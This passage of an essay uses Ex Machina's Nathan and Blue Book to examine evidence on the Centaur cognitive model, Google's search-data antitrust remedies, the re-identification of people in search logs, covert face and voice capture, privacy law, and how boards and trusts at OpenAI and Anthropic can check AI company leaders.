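A model can predict a person's choice without knowing how the person arrived at it. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understood the experiments. They took the four tasks on which it did best and changed the text. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order always to answer "J", which a system that followed instructions would have obeyed. Centaur kept predicting the human choices and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the list of past choices, it still beat those models on two.

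They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But Centaur did significantly worse on every altered version than with the full text, so it was using some of what they removed. Four tasks out of 160 is also a small sample, especially since these were the ones where Centaur had the biggest lead.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader version of the test. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text across 27 experiments. When they kept the sequence of choices but blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned and fell below chance. This drop is hard to explain if the models were only continuing a pattern of key presses.

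This defends models like Centaur against the harshest criticism, but it counts against Nathan's approach. Psychologists know exactly what was on the screen when a volunteer pressed a key, whereas Blue Book's records show which results it displayed but not what happened in someone's life to make them search. If choices mean so little without their context, search records are a poor guide to the thinking behind the searches.

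The models' skill also didn't generalize well. When Oh and Gobet tested them on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 models did better than the best model with no psychological training.

Centaur can also reach humanlike results in ways people probably don't. In the spaceship game, a player can repeat whichever choice earned a reward last time, or work out which ship tends to reach which planet and plan accordingly. People do both, and Centaur produced the same mixture when it played by itself. Yet *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for such planning. In other tests, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of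 Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) mentions critics' complaints that it recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. When The New York Times asked Binz, he agreed that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, but he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for such theories. Oh and Gobet see a similar use for their models, which can estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all.

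Nathan could answer that he wanted to build a mind, not explain the human one. That is fair, but then his search records would just be material that happened to work, and he shouldn't call them a map of how people think.

### What Google's searches are worth

Nathan also claims that his rivals saw searches only as a way to make money. In August 2024, after a court in Washington had looked closely at what Google does with its searches, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. He put Google's share of American searches at almost 90% in 2020, and almost 95% on mobile devices.

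Blue Book's 94% share of searches is barely an exaggeration, except that it covers the whole internet. A company with 90% of searches receives nine for every one that goes to a rival, and a company with 94% receives nearly 16.

That difference reinforces itself. When people click on one result and ignore another, their choice shows which was more useful, and the search engine can rank them better next time. Better results attract more users, who supply more clicks. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes Mehta's finding that Google's contracts denied rivals the queries they needed to compete. Improving the search engine was therefore an obvious use for the data, though Nathan doesn't mention it.

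In September 2025, Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, but he refused to include its advertising data or to make it sell its Chrome browser (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The user data covers queries, the ranking of results and what people did on the results page, according to Sharma's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026). Competitors will get a single snapshot, which they could use for AI products as well as search engines, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

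Google wants the courts to exclude AI companies from access to its search data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes its argument that they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". Google has an interest in keeping its data from them, but the point counts against Nathan, since these companies built their models without its search logs. Sharma thinks Google's index and user data still give it an unbeatable advantage in services that combine search with AI. Both may be right, because a chatbot can learn to converse without anyone's search history and still give better answers when it can use a good search engine.

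No one had received any of the data by late May 2026, and a technical committee had not yet settled the licence terms and privacy safeguards. That month Mehta refused to suspend the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was still months away. The government has also appealed, and MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that it wants to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

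### Finding one person in the log

The privacy safeguards matter because removing names from a search log may not hide the people in it. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to study. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days, two New York Times reporters worked out that number 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but other people had already copied it.

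Arnold's searches were enough to find her house, but they gave a false idea of what was on her mind. She had searched for a string of medical complaints, which might have suggested that she was seriously ill. She told the reporters that she often looked up conditions for worried friends.

Nathan only wants someone lonely and decent, so he doesn't need to understand Caleb that well. A long search history offers plenty of clues to both traits. Murphy suggests that Nathan built profiles of his employees' lifestyles and personalities, perhaps by "psychographic" methods like those the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to use on Facebook users. The comparison gives little reason to trust these methods, because when Cambridge Analytica came under attack over its data, it said the data was virtually useless for psychological profiling and gave results barely better than guessing. The company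 had good reason to play down its abilities then, but it had just as good a reason to exaggerate them earlier, when it was looking for clients.

Language models have made this kind of guesswork cheaper. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 real Reddit comments and asked it to infer the writers' traits, such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right as much as 85% of the time. Comments are longer than searches and reveal more, but Blue Book would have years of Caleb's searches.

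Even an accurate profile can pick the wrong person. Suppose Blue Book has 10,000 employees, of whom 100 would suit Nathan's experiment, and his software judges each of them correctly 90% of the time. It will pick out 90 of the 100, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only one in 12 people on its list will be suitable. Nathan can tolerate this because he needs only one person, so he can ignore the doubtful cases and study the best few himself. The errors would be a serious fault if he meant to act against everyone on the list. If Caleb had been indifferent to Ava, Nathan could have sent him home and held another lottery.

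### Chats as training data

Nathan's description of search records fits chatbot conversations better. People explain a problem to a chatbot, tell it what they have already tried and complain when it misunderstands them. These conversations supply much of the context that a search log lacks, and AI labs collect them as a by-product of a service that millions of people use.

Several AI companies train their models on users' conversations. OpenAI uses conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless people switch this off in their settings, but it excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic generally didn't train on consumer users' chats until August 2025, when it asked them whether it could, using a form with the switch already set to "on". It keeps chats for up to five years if users agree and for about 30 days if they refuse.

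These settings give users more say than Nathan did, since he asked nobody. But many people keep the default, so the company that sets it probably decides what happens to most of the chats.

Opting out of training also doesn't necessarily prevent profiling. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them, though not at first in the European Union or Britain. In early 2026, OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT that relate to what the user is discussing. Neither company needs to train a model on a conversation to use it this way. If Blue Book had let Caleb keep his searches out of Ava's training, Nathan could still have read them and invited him to stay.

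## Faces and voices taken from phones

Nathan says he collected the faces and voices that went into Ava by switching on every phone camera and microphone on the planet. If that is true, the people recorded didn't give him this data themselves, whereas Caleb typed his own searches into Blue Book. The networks of 2014 may not have been able to carry everything the phones picked up.

### An hour of video from every phone

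Cisco (2015), a maker of network equipment, estimated that the world's mobile networks carried 30 exabytes of data in 2014. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Cisco also reckoned that live video from a GoPro, a small sports camera, used about 5 megabytes a minute, which will do as a guess for low-quality video from a phone. The world had 2.7 billion smartphone subscriptions by the end of that year, according to Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic dominated by top five apps* (2015). Counting each subscription as one phone, an hour of video from all of them works out like this:

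- Each phone sends 60 × 5, or 300, megabytes.
- Together, 2.7 billion phones send 0.81 exabytes.
- Mobile networks normally carried 30 ÷ 365, or about 0.082, exabytes a day.
- Nathan's hour would therefore add about ten days' worth of traffic.

The networks would have needed to carry nearly 240 times their usual load, and they would have failed long before reaching it. Wi-Fi would have carried some of the traffic, but not enough to prevent this. A later forecast by Cisco (2015) put all internet traffic in 2014 at 59.9 exabytes a month, so Nathan's video would still have been about ten times what the whole internet normally carried in an hour.

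Bateman could have had each phone store its hour of video and send it in small pieces over a month of nights, which would have added less than 1.5% to the world's internet traffic. The phones' owners were a bigger risk, because recording runs down the battery and 300 megabytes was about a seventh of what the average 4G connection used in a month. If only one owner in a million had noticed anything odd, that would still be 2,700 people, some of whom would have known how to find out where the data was going.

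Taking a sample would have been much safer. One phone in a thousand is 2.7 million phones, and at the same rate only about three owners would have noticed. An hour of video from each phone comes to 0.81 petabytes in total. Sending it all at once would have raised mobile traffic by about a quarter for that hour, but spreading it over a day would have added only 1%. Nathan could have stored it on about 200 ordinary four-terabyte hard drives, instead of 200,000.

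He would still have had 2.7 million hours of video, or about 300 years. Most of it would have shown ceilings and the insides of pockets, but if only one hour in a hundred contained a face in conversation, he would have had 27,000 useful hours. His claim that he used every phone is the least believable part of his story, and he did not need that many. Perhaps he took a sample and exaggerated to Caleb, as he does about other things.

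### What Meta got by asking

Nathan might not have needed to take faces and voices from phones. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, collected them for much the same purpose. Between June 2024 and May 2025, 4,284 people in ten American cities talked in pairs on camera. All gave informed consent, and Meta paid them. The released recordings total 4,065 hours.

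Each session lasted an hour and consisted of short conversations on set topics. In one, a participant had to describe being criticised unfairly. Meta also hired actors to improvise behaviour that seldom happens in a laboratory, such as bullying, which would have been wrong to inflict on participants. About half of the other pairs already knew each other. Some participants reviewed striking moments and described what they had been feeling and why.

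Meta's researchers used the recordings to train models that animate a virtual person. The models take the sound of both sides of a conversation and generate one person's facial expressions and gestures, including nods and smiles while listening. One version also uses video of the other person, so the virtual person can smile back. The researchers connected a version to a language model that supplied the speech. This is close to the problem Nathan says he solved with phones, except that he would also have had to make a physical face that could move in these ways.

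In some respects Meta's recordings are better than Nathan's. A phone usually sees only one of the people talking, but a machine has to see both to learn when to return a smile. Meta also had good cameras, a microphone on each person and, for some moments, the participants' own account of their feelings. Nathan could have afforded to do the same. Meta recorded 5,098 sessions of two people each, so at a generous $100 an hour he would have paid the participants about $1 million, plus the cost of studios and staff. He couldn't have found a ready-made collection like it in 2014. Two of the older sets that Agrawal and colleagues list for comparison contain 100 hours and 12.5 hours.

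The phones offer a wider range of people and less guarded behavior than Meta could get. Meta's participants were all adult native speakers of English in the United States, and those who took a personality test were more outgoing than average. They knew about the cameras, and a moderator steered them away from politics and personal details. Meta also threw out several hundred hours in which a person or a checking program found sensitive material. Phones could record people breaking off an engagement or lying to the police, which nobody was doing in Meta's studios. Ava has to catch Caleb in small lies and persuade him that she loves him, so Nathan might prefer people who didn't know he was watching.

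A machine can't learn much about lying from a recording of a liar unless the false statements are labeled. Nathan's footage had no such labels, while Meta could ask people what they had been thinking. The secret recordings would have given Ava more variety, but there is no good reason to think she needed them to learn to read faces.

### The financier and the webcams

Garland told Scientific American that, before filming, one of the people involved in financing *Ex Machina* doubted audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather this sort of data. Garland couldn't see why anyone would accept a walking, talking robot but not that. Then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing surveillance on a scale that Garland said was "bigger than we could have even dreamed".

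Garland remembers Snowden's leaks coming after the film was in production. IBTimes UK dates the first leak to June 2013, and filming started that July, so he was probably counting pre-production. Either way, he had written the phone scene before he could have read about the leaks. He suspected that the AI films of the time were really about surveillance. SlashFilm's *A.I. Isn't What Drives The Anxiety Behind Ex Machina* quotes a similar remark he made to NPR, that people don't understand how their phones and laptops work, but the devices "seem to understand a lot about us".

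The leak that most resembles Nathan's scheme came out in February 2014, after Garland had shot the film. The Guardian's *GCHQ OPTIC NERVE* (2014) revealed that GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, had collected pictures from Yahoo webcam chats in bulk, with help from the NSA, whether or not it suspected the people in them of anything. In six months of 2008 it collected images from more than 1.8 million accounts, including many sexual ones. Satter (2014) pointed out in *UK spies intercept webcam pics, nudity* that nobody outside the agency knows the total. Firstpost reports that the programme began as a prototype in 2008 and was still running in 2012, and that GCHQ declined to comment on intelligence matters.

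GCHQ intercepted video chats that people had started themselves, rather than switching on their cameras, and saved one picture every five minutes. Ordinary video would have shown about 7,500 frames in that time, so the collection would have been useless for teaching Ava how a smile spreads across a face. Nathan didn't care whose faces he had, but GCHQ wanted to recognise people, and it used the pictures to test facial recognition, keep track of its targets and look for new ones.

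The agency's attitude to the law is more like his. The Guardian quotes a 2008 document in which analysts agreed to consider the legality of automatic face matching "once it had been developed". They expected that matching accurate enough to be useful would probably count as proportionate, meaning that the benefit justified the intrusion. But the accuracy of a tool doesn't settle whether anyone should use it on millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

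Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, traces GCHQ's legal cover to section 8 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Nathan has no such authority, so there is none for a minister or court to withdraw.

### How people come to agree

Yahoo's users did not know that GCHQ was keeping their pictures, so Optic Nerve was secret capture, like Nathan's. Companies more often get some form of agreement, though it isn't always meaningful. They can bury the capture in terms of service that few users read, or pressure people who know what the company wants but would lose something by refusing. Consent is free only if people understand the request and can refuse it without losing anything they already have. Meta's paid conversations meet that standard fairly well, since people who declined missed a fee but kept their jobs and phones.

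Elon Musk's xAI seems to have pressured employees to provide data. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted the faces and voices of its AI tutors, who help train its models by rating their answers. A company lawyer told staff at a meeting that April that xAI needed the data to teach its avatars "how to act and appear like human beings", according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* says the company had asked the tutors to sign a form giving it a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use their likeness. Nobody at the meeting made clear whether they could refuse. A week later, the tutors received a note saying that providing such data was "a job requirement".

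About three months after the meeting, xAI launched Ani, an animated girlfriend whom users can put in lingerie. Some of the employees who had supplied their faces and voices disliked how sexualised she was. This account depends on reporting by one newspaper, the Journal, which had seen documents. When asked about it, xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies."

Like Nathan, the company boss here used recordings of real people to make an artificial woman more convincing. xAI's tutors knew about it, unlike the phone owners Nathan recorded. But the tutors had to consider their wages when deciding whether to let the company use their faces, and a person can't revoke a perpetual licence after finding out what the company has made with it.

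Employers have since asked for other kinds of data. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta began recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to teach AI agents how people do office work. Meta said it wouldn't use the records to judge anyone's performance, but about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. In August Musk told staff at SpaceX that its AI, Grok, would learn from the company's information, including their work, and that they would "effectively be the parents". He made this sound like an honour, much as Nathan does when he tells Caleb he was chosen. The company hadn't explained publicly which employee data it would use.

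SpaceX hasn't said whether employees can refuse its plan, so it's unclear whether the plan amounts to pressure. Caleb's nondisclosure agreement is more clearly pressure, because he would lose the week he thinks he has won if he refused to sign.

### What courts have decided

A recent California case involved recording through phones, though not with their cameras. Flo, an app women use to track their periods, contained Meta software that secretly recorded their answers to questions about their last period and whether they wanted to get pregnant. On 1 August 2025 a jury found that Meta had broken California's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025). Meta had argued that it never meant to collect health data and that its terms forbade apps from sending it any.

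The jury reached no verdict on the other companies in the case. Google and Flurry, an analytics company, settled before the trial and Flo settled during it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions*. The settlements total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms that brought the case.

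The judge let the verdict against Meta stand that September but had not yet set the damages. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) gives the lawyers' estimate of up to 1.6 million claimants. California allows $5,000 for each violation, so one violation per person would come to as much as $8 billion. However, a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* explains.

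Flo's users had their data captured without their knowledge, because the app's privacy policy had told them something different. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had already concluded this in 2021.

Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri, its voice assistant. Owners of Apple devices said Siri had recorded private conversations when nobody had activated it. Apple denied any wrongdoing, and the case ended without a finding. In 2019, Apple had apologised for having contractors listen to some Siri recordings. That practice is closer to buried capture, since Apple had told customers that it used recordings to improve Siri but had not made clear that strangers might hear them.

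Texas sued Meta because Facebook used to scan the photographs people uploaded and suggest names for the people in them, which Texas said it did without proper consent. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2024, again without admitting that it had broken the law. Facebook had switched the feature on by default, so this was also closer to buried disclosure than to secret capture, at least for people with accounts. People who had never joined Facebook but appeared in a friend's photograph hadn't accepted its terms.

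Large settlements show that a company would rather pay than risk a trial, but they don't establish what it did. Only the Flo case produced a finding that a large technology company had recorded people illegally.

### The laws Nathan would break

Existing laws would be enough to get Nathan in trouble. American law has banned breaking into other people's computers since the 1980s, and phones count as computers. Federal wiretap law has made it a crime since 1968 to secretly record a private conversation between other people. One participant's consent is usually enough under that law, so Nathan might argue that phone owners had consented by accepting some clause in Blue Book's terms. That wouldn't help him in California, where everyone in a confidential conversation has to agree to the recording.

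In Europe he would also be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A recording of an identifiable person's face or voice is personal data, even without a name attached. Nathan would need a legal basis for collecting it and would have to tell people what he was doing. A regulator could fine Blue Book up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Laws on biometric data fit Nathan's case less well than they seem to. The GDPR has stricter rules for such data when a company uses it to identify someone, but Nathan only wanted to know how faces move. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans or voiceprints, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this law doesn't cover a face scan that can't identify anyone.

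The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" (automatic bulk copying) of faces from the internet or CCTV. The ban fits companies such as Clearview AI, which gathered billions of photographs from the web so police could search for people by face.

The EU bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. Nathan took his pictures from phone cameras, and he wasn't building a database for recognising people. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said the ban doesn't cover other biometric data, such as voices, or scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of imaginary people. Ava's voice is therefore outside the ban, and her expressions come from something much like that kind of model.

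If Bateman had kept the footage to look people up by face, he would have come closer to what the ban forbids. Even then, he might escape the AI Act because the footage came from phone cameras, but he would not escape the GDPR or the laws on hacking. Lawmakers wrote the newer rules mainly to stop companies from identifying people, while the older ones protect people from someone who listens in without caring who they are.

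### What the phone makers knew

None of these laws would affect Nathan if nobody reported him, and he claims that the phone manufacturers were too guilty themselves to report him. An essay on Scraps from the Loft says this is accurate of the technology industry, where companies keep quiet about one another's abuses because each has its own to hide. The motive is believable, but the essay gives no example of a company that kept quiet for this reason.

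Real companies have often been quick to complain. When the Guardian exposed Optic Nerve, Yahoo said it had known nothing and called the reported spying "completely unacceptable", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This only partly tests Nathan's claim, because Yahoo was accusing a government and the newspaper had already made the story public. In its defence in the Flo case, Meta blamed the app for sending it data that Meta's terms prohibited.

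Apple is a better test of Nathan's reasoning because it makes phones. In January 2019, reporters discovered that Facebook was paying people, some of them teenagers, to install an app that let it watch nearly everything they did on their phones. Apple publicly said Facebook had broken its rules, and it disabled Facebook's internal iPhone apps. At the time, Apple's own contractors were listening to Siri recordings, which the public learned that July. By Nathan's reasoning, Apple should have kept quiet, but it had an interest in embarrassing a rival and protecting its reputation for privacy.

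A phone maker may still have kept such a secret, since a well-kept secret leaves little evidence. GCHQ hid Optic Nerve for more than five years. But Nathan's arrangement would need every manufacturer to be guilty, and to stay quiet even when speaking could damage a competitor. It also wouldn't silence the network operators who carried the video, or an engineer at a manufacturer who had seen what the phones were sending and, like Snowden, decided to tell a newspaper.

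## Who can check the head of an AI company?

If an engineer told a newspaper what Nathan was doing with the world's phones, the public would know, but Nathan would still run Blue Book. When The Verge asked Garland in 2015 whether people were complicit with technology companies, he said he found it somewhat reassuring that Snowden had exposed governments, because citizens who get angry enough can vote out a democratic government. He wasn't sure they could do that to a big technology company. He told Time Out that such companies were "not accountable". A commentary on the film from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, similarly complains that a lack of oversight leaves private firms without any controls.

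Garland slightly overstates voters' control over governments, since they could do nothing about the mass surveillance until Snowden revealed it. Voters also have a little more power over companies than he suggests. They can't dismiss a chief executive, but they can elect people to regulate him. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a podcast interview the day after the American elections of November 2026. She said the industry had spent money to defeat candidates who talked about regulating AI, and that it hadn't worked very well, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

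To check Nathan, someone would have to find out what he was doing and have the power to stop him. The threat of punishment might also deter him. Few people have all of these powers over the head of a real AI company, and some founders have made sure that their shareholders do not have them all.

### Elections the founder always wins

A company with outside shareholders holds elections, though its users can't vote in them. Shareholders choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. Each share normally carries one vote, but Zuckerberg owns a special class of Meta shares with ten votes each. In recent years he has held roughly 13% of the stock. Out of every 100 shares, that gives him 130 votes against everyone else's 87, or 60% of the total. The other shareholders can't outvote him even if they all vote together, and he can replace any director who wants to dismiss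 him.

Other shareholders can still complain, but those at Meta couldn't make Zuckerberg act on children's safety. The company spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

The same report says that power at SpaceX became concentrated in Musk's hands when the company recently sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX now makes Grok, so Musk and Zuckerberg each dominate a company that builds large AI models. In this respect they resemble Nathan more than most of their rivals do. But their companies have to publish accounts, and an unhappy shareholder can sue. Blue Book may not have any shareholders apart from Nathan.

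A committee doesn't help much either if nobody knows who is on it. In January 2014, the year *Ex Machina* premiered, Google bought the London company DeepMind, whose founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google never published the members' names, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board had ever objected to anything or even met.

### Four days in November

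OpenAI's founders made a more public attempt to restrain whoever ran it. They set it up as a charity in 2015. When it needed investors in 2019, it created a profit-making arm with a cap on their returns and kept the charity's board in control. The directors could put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit and dismiss the chief executive. Altman chose to hold no shares, a decision he now regrets, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Without shares he couldn't outvote anyone, so on paper he was much easier to remove than Zuckerberg.

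OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. On a video call, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and one of its directors, told him he was fired, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in the China Entrepreneur article *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

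The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for OpenAI without him. About 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, so employees could leave without losing much. They also had a financial reason to want him back, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

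Altman prefers to credit the mission. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that when a podcaster asked him about the 700 employees, he said he had gathered people who believed in the same goal. No doubt many did, but the board also made it easy to side with him by telling staff so little about its reasons. Even people who had helped to remove him changed sides. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with his management, but she and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, and China Entrepreneur says her signature was the first.

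The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. An independent review found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Perhaps employees would have backed the directors if they had explained what was wrong with a particular model. But the directors would have had only days to persuade them, against a popular boss and another company that could offer the employees jobs.

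Nathan relies less on popularity. If Blue Book had a board, it could dismiss him without many close colleagues resigning, because he doesn't seem to have any. Programmers who admire his code, which Caleb compares to Mozart, might still quit in protest. A bigger problem for the directors is that Nathan would still have Ava and the keycard at his house.

Toner voted to dismiss Altman, and she told the podcast's host that she would of course do it again. When asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said that if people's hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, they are in pretty bad shape. She wants structures that involve more people with different points of view. This is a good argument because it holds even if Altman is completely trustworthy. But OpenAI had such a structure in 2023, and it held out for four days against the chief executive's supporters.

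### A committee that can stop a release

The board's defeat set off an effort to restructure OpenAI, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

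The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to block the change, but they negotiated instead. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had obtained concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The most useful one allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

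A committee's power to delay a model is a real improvement on the power to dismiss the chief executive. Hundreds of employees are unlikely to resign over a late product, so the committee can act without risking the whole company. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the Not For Private Gain campaign against the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It also welcomed a rule that the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

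Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. The committee can reverse a bad decision only if it learns of the decision and is willing to overrule him.

Willingness is hard to judge from outside. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in the law of charities, told Stokel-Walker that it is difficult to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. She also said that many directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, and that the possible profits might dazzle them. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* lists Altman as a member of the foundation's board in October 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence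 that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Delaware's conditions gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was one. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The foundation now has the minimum of two directors with no company board seat to lose. The boards have also gained two bankers, the heads of Nubank and BNY, as OpenAI considers selling shares to the public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

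Christiano knows enough to question what OpenAI's researchers tell him, which can't be true of many directors. But he used to work for the American government body that tests AI models, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions a complaint that companies hire such officials to influence regulation. Even if nobody intends that, a government tester who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to soften criticism of its models.

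### Seven founders and a trust

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board tried to remove Altman. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. The buyers got very little say in how Amodei runs the company.

Control of Anthropic rests mostly on two special shares. One gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the founders decides how to cast them. The other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together, because they apply to different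 votes.

Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Added to the special share's 50.1%, that gives the seven founders about 61% if they all agree, which is about what Zuckerberg has at Meta. Unlike Zuckerberg, Amodei can be outvoted, because any four of the other founders can direct the special share against him. With their own shares, those four would have about 56.5% of the vote. If the founders can't form a majority, the special share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

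Seven people are a better check than one only if they sometimes disagree. Amodei's sister Daniela is one of the seven and chairs the board, and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI. They may catch one another's slips, but because they left for the same reasons, they will probably make some of the same mistakes.

The trust is supposed to supply people who think differently. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they could do it in steps:

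1. The trustees choose four directors who are prepared to act against him.
2. Those four outvote the three directors whom the founders elect.
3. The board appoints another chief executive.

The plan could fail at the first step. When the trust fills one particular seat of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold its approval and put the matter to a vote of employees. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes this rule, relaying a report by TechCrunch. The rule in effect gives Anthropic's employees a small, formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in their revolt. If the employees sided with Amodei, the trust might be left with three reliable directors out of seven, one short of a majority.

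Vacancies also affect who can check a chief executive. In early October 2026, before the IPO, one of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since May. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). He could have used the casting vote to release a model, but not where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include his own dismissal.

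Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to hold so much responsibility is a gamble on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. The trustees choose their own successors. The prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management, and Frazier hadn't seen anything in it that requires executives to leave a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

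Companies can also have influence that their shares and board seats don't reflect. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Anthropic mostly gives such partners shares without votes, and Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either.

### Leaving, and saying why

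Employees may know about a problem long before a director does, but may be too frightened to mention it. Caleb's nondisclosure agreement has a real counterpart at OpenAI, which had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, as the news site Vox revealed in May 2024. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and people who refused to sign it risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said refusing would have cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

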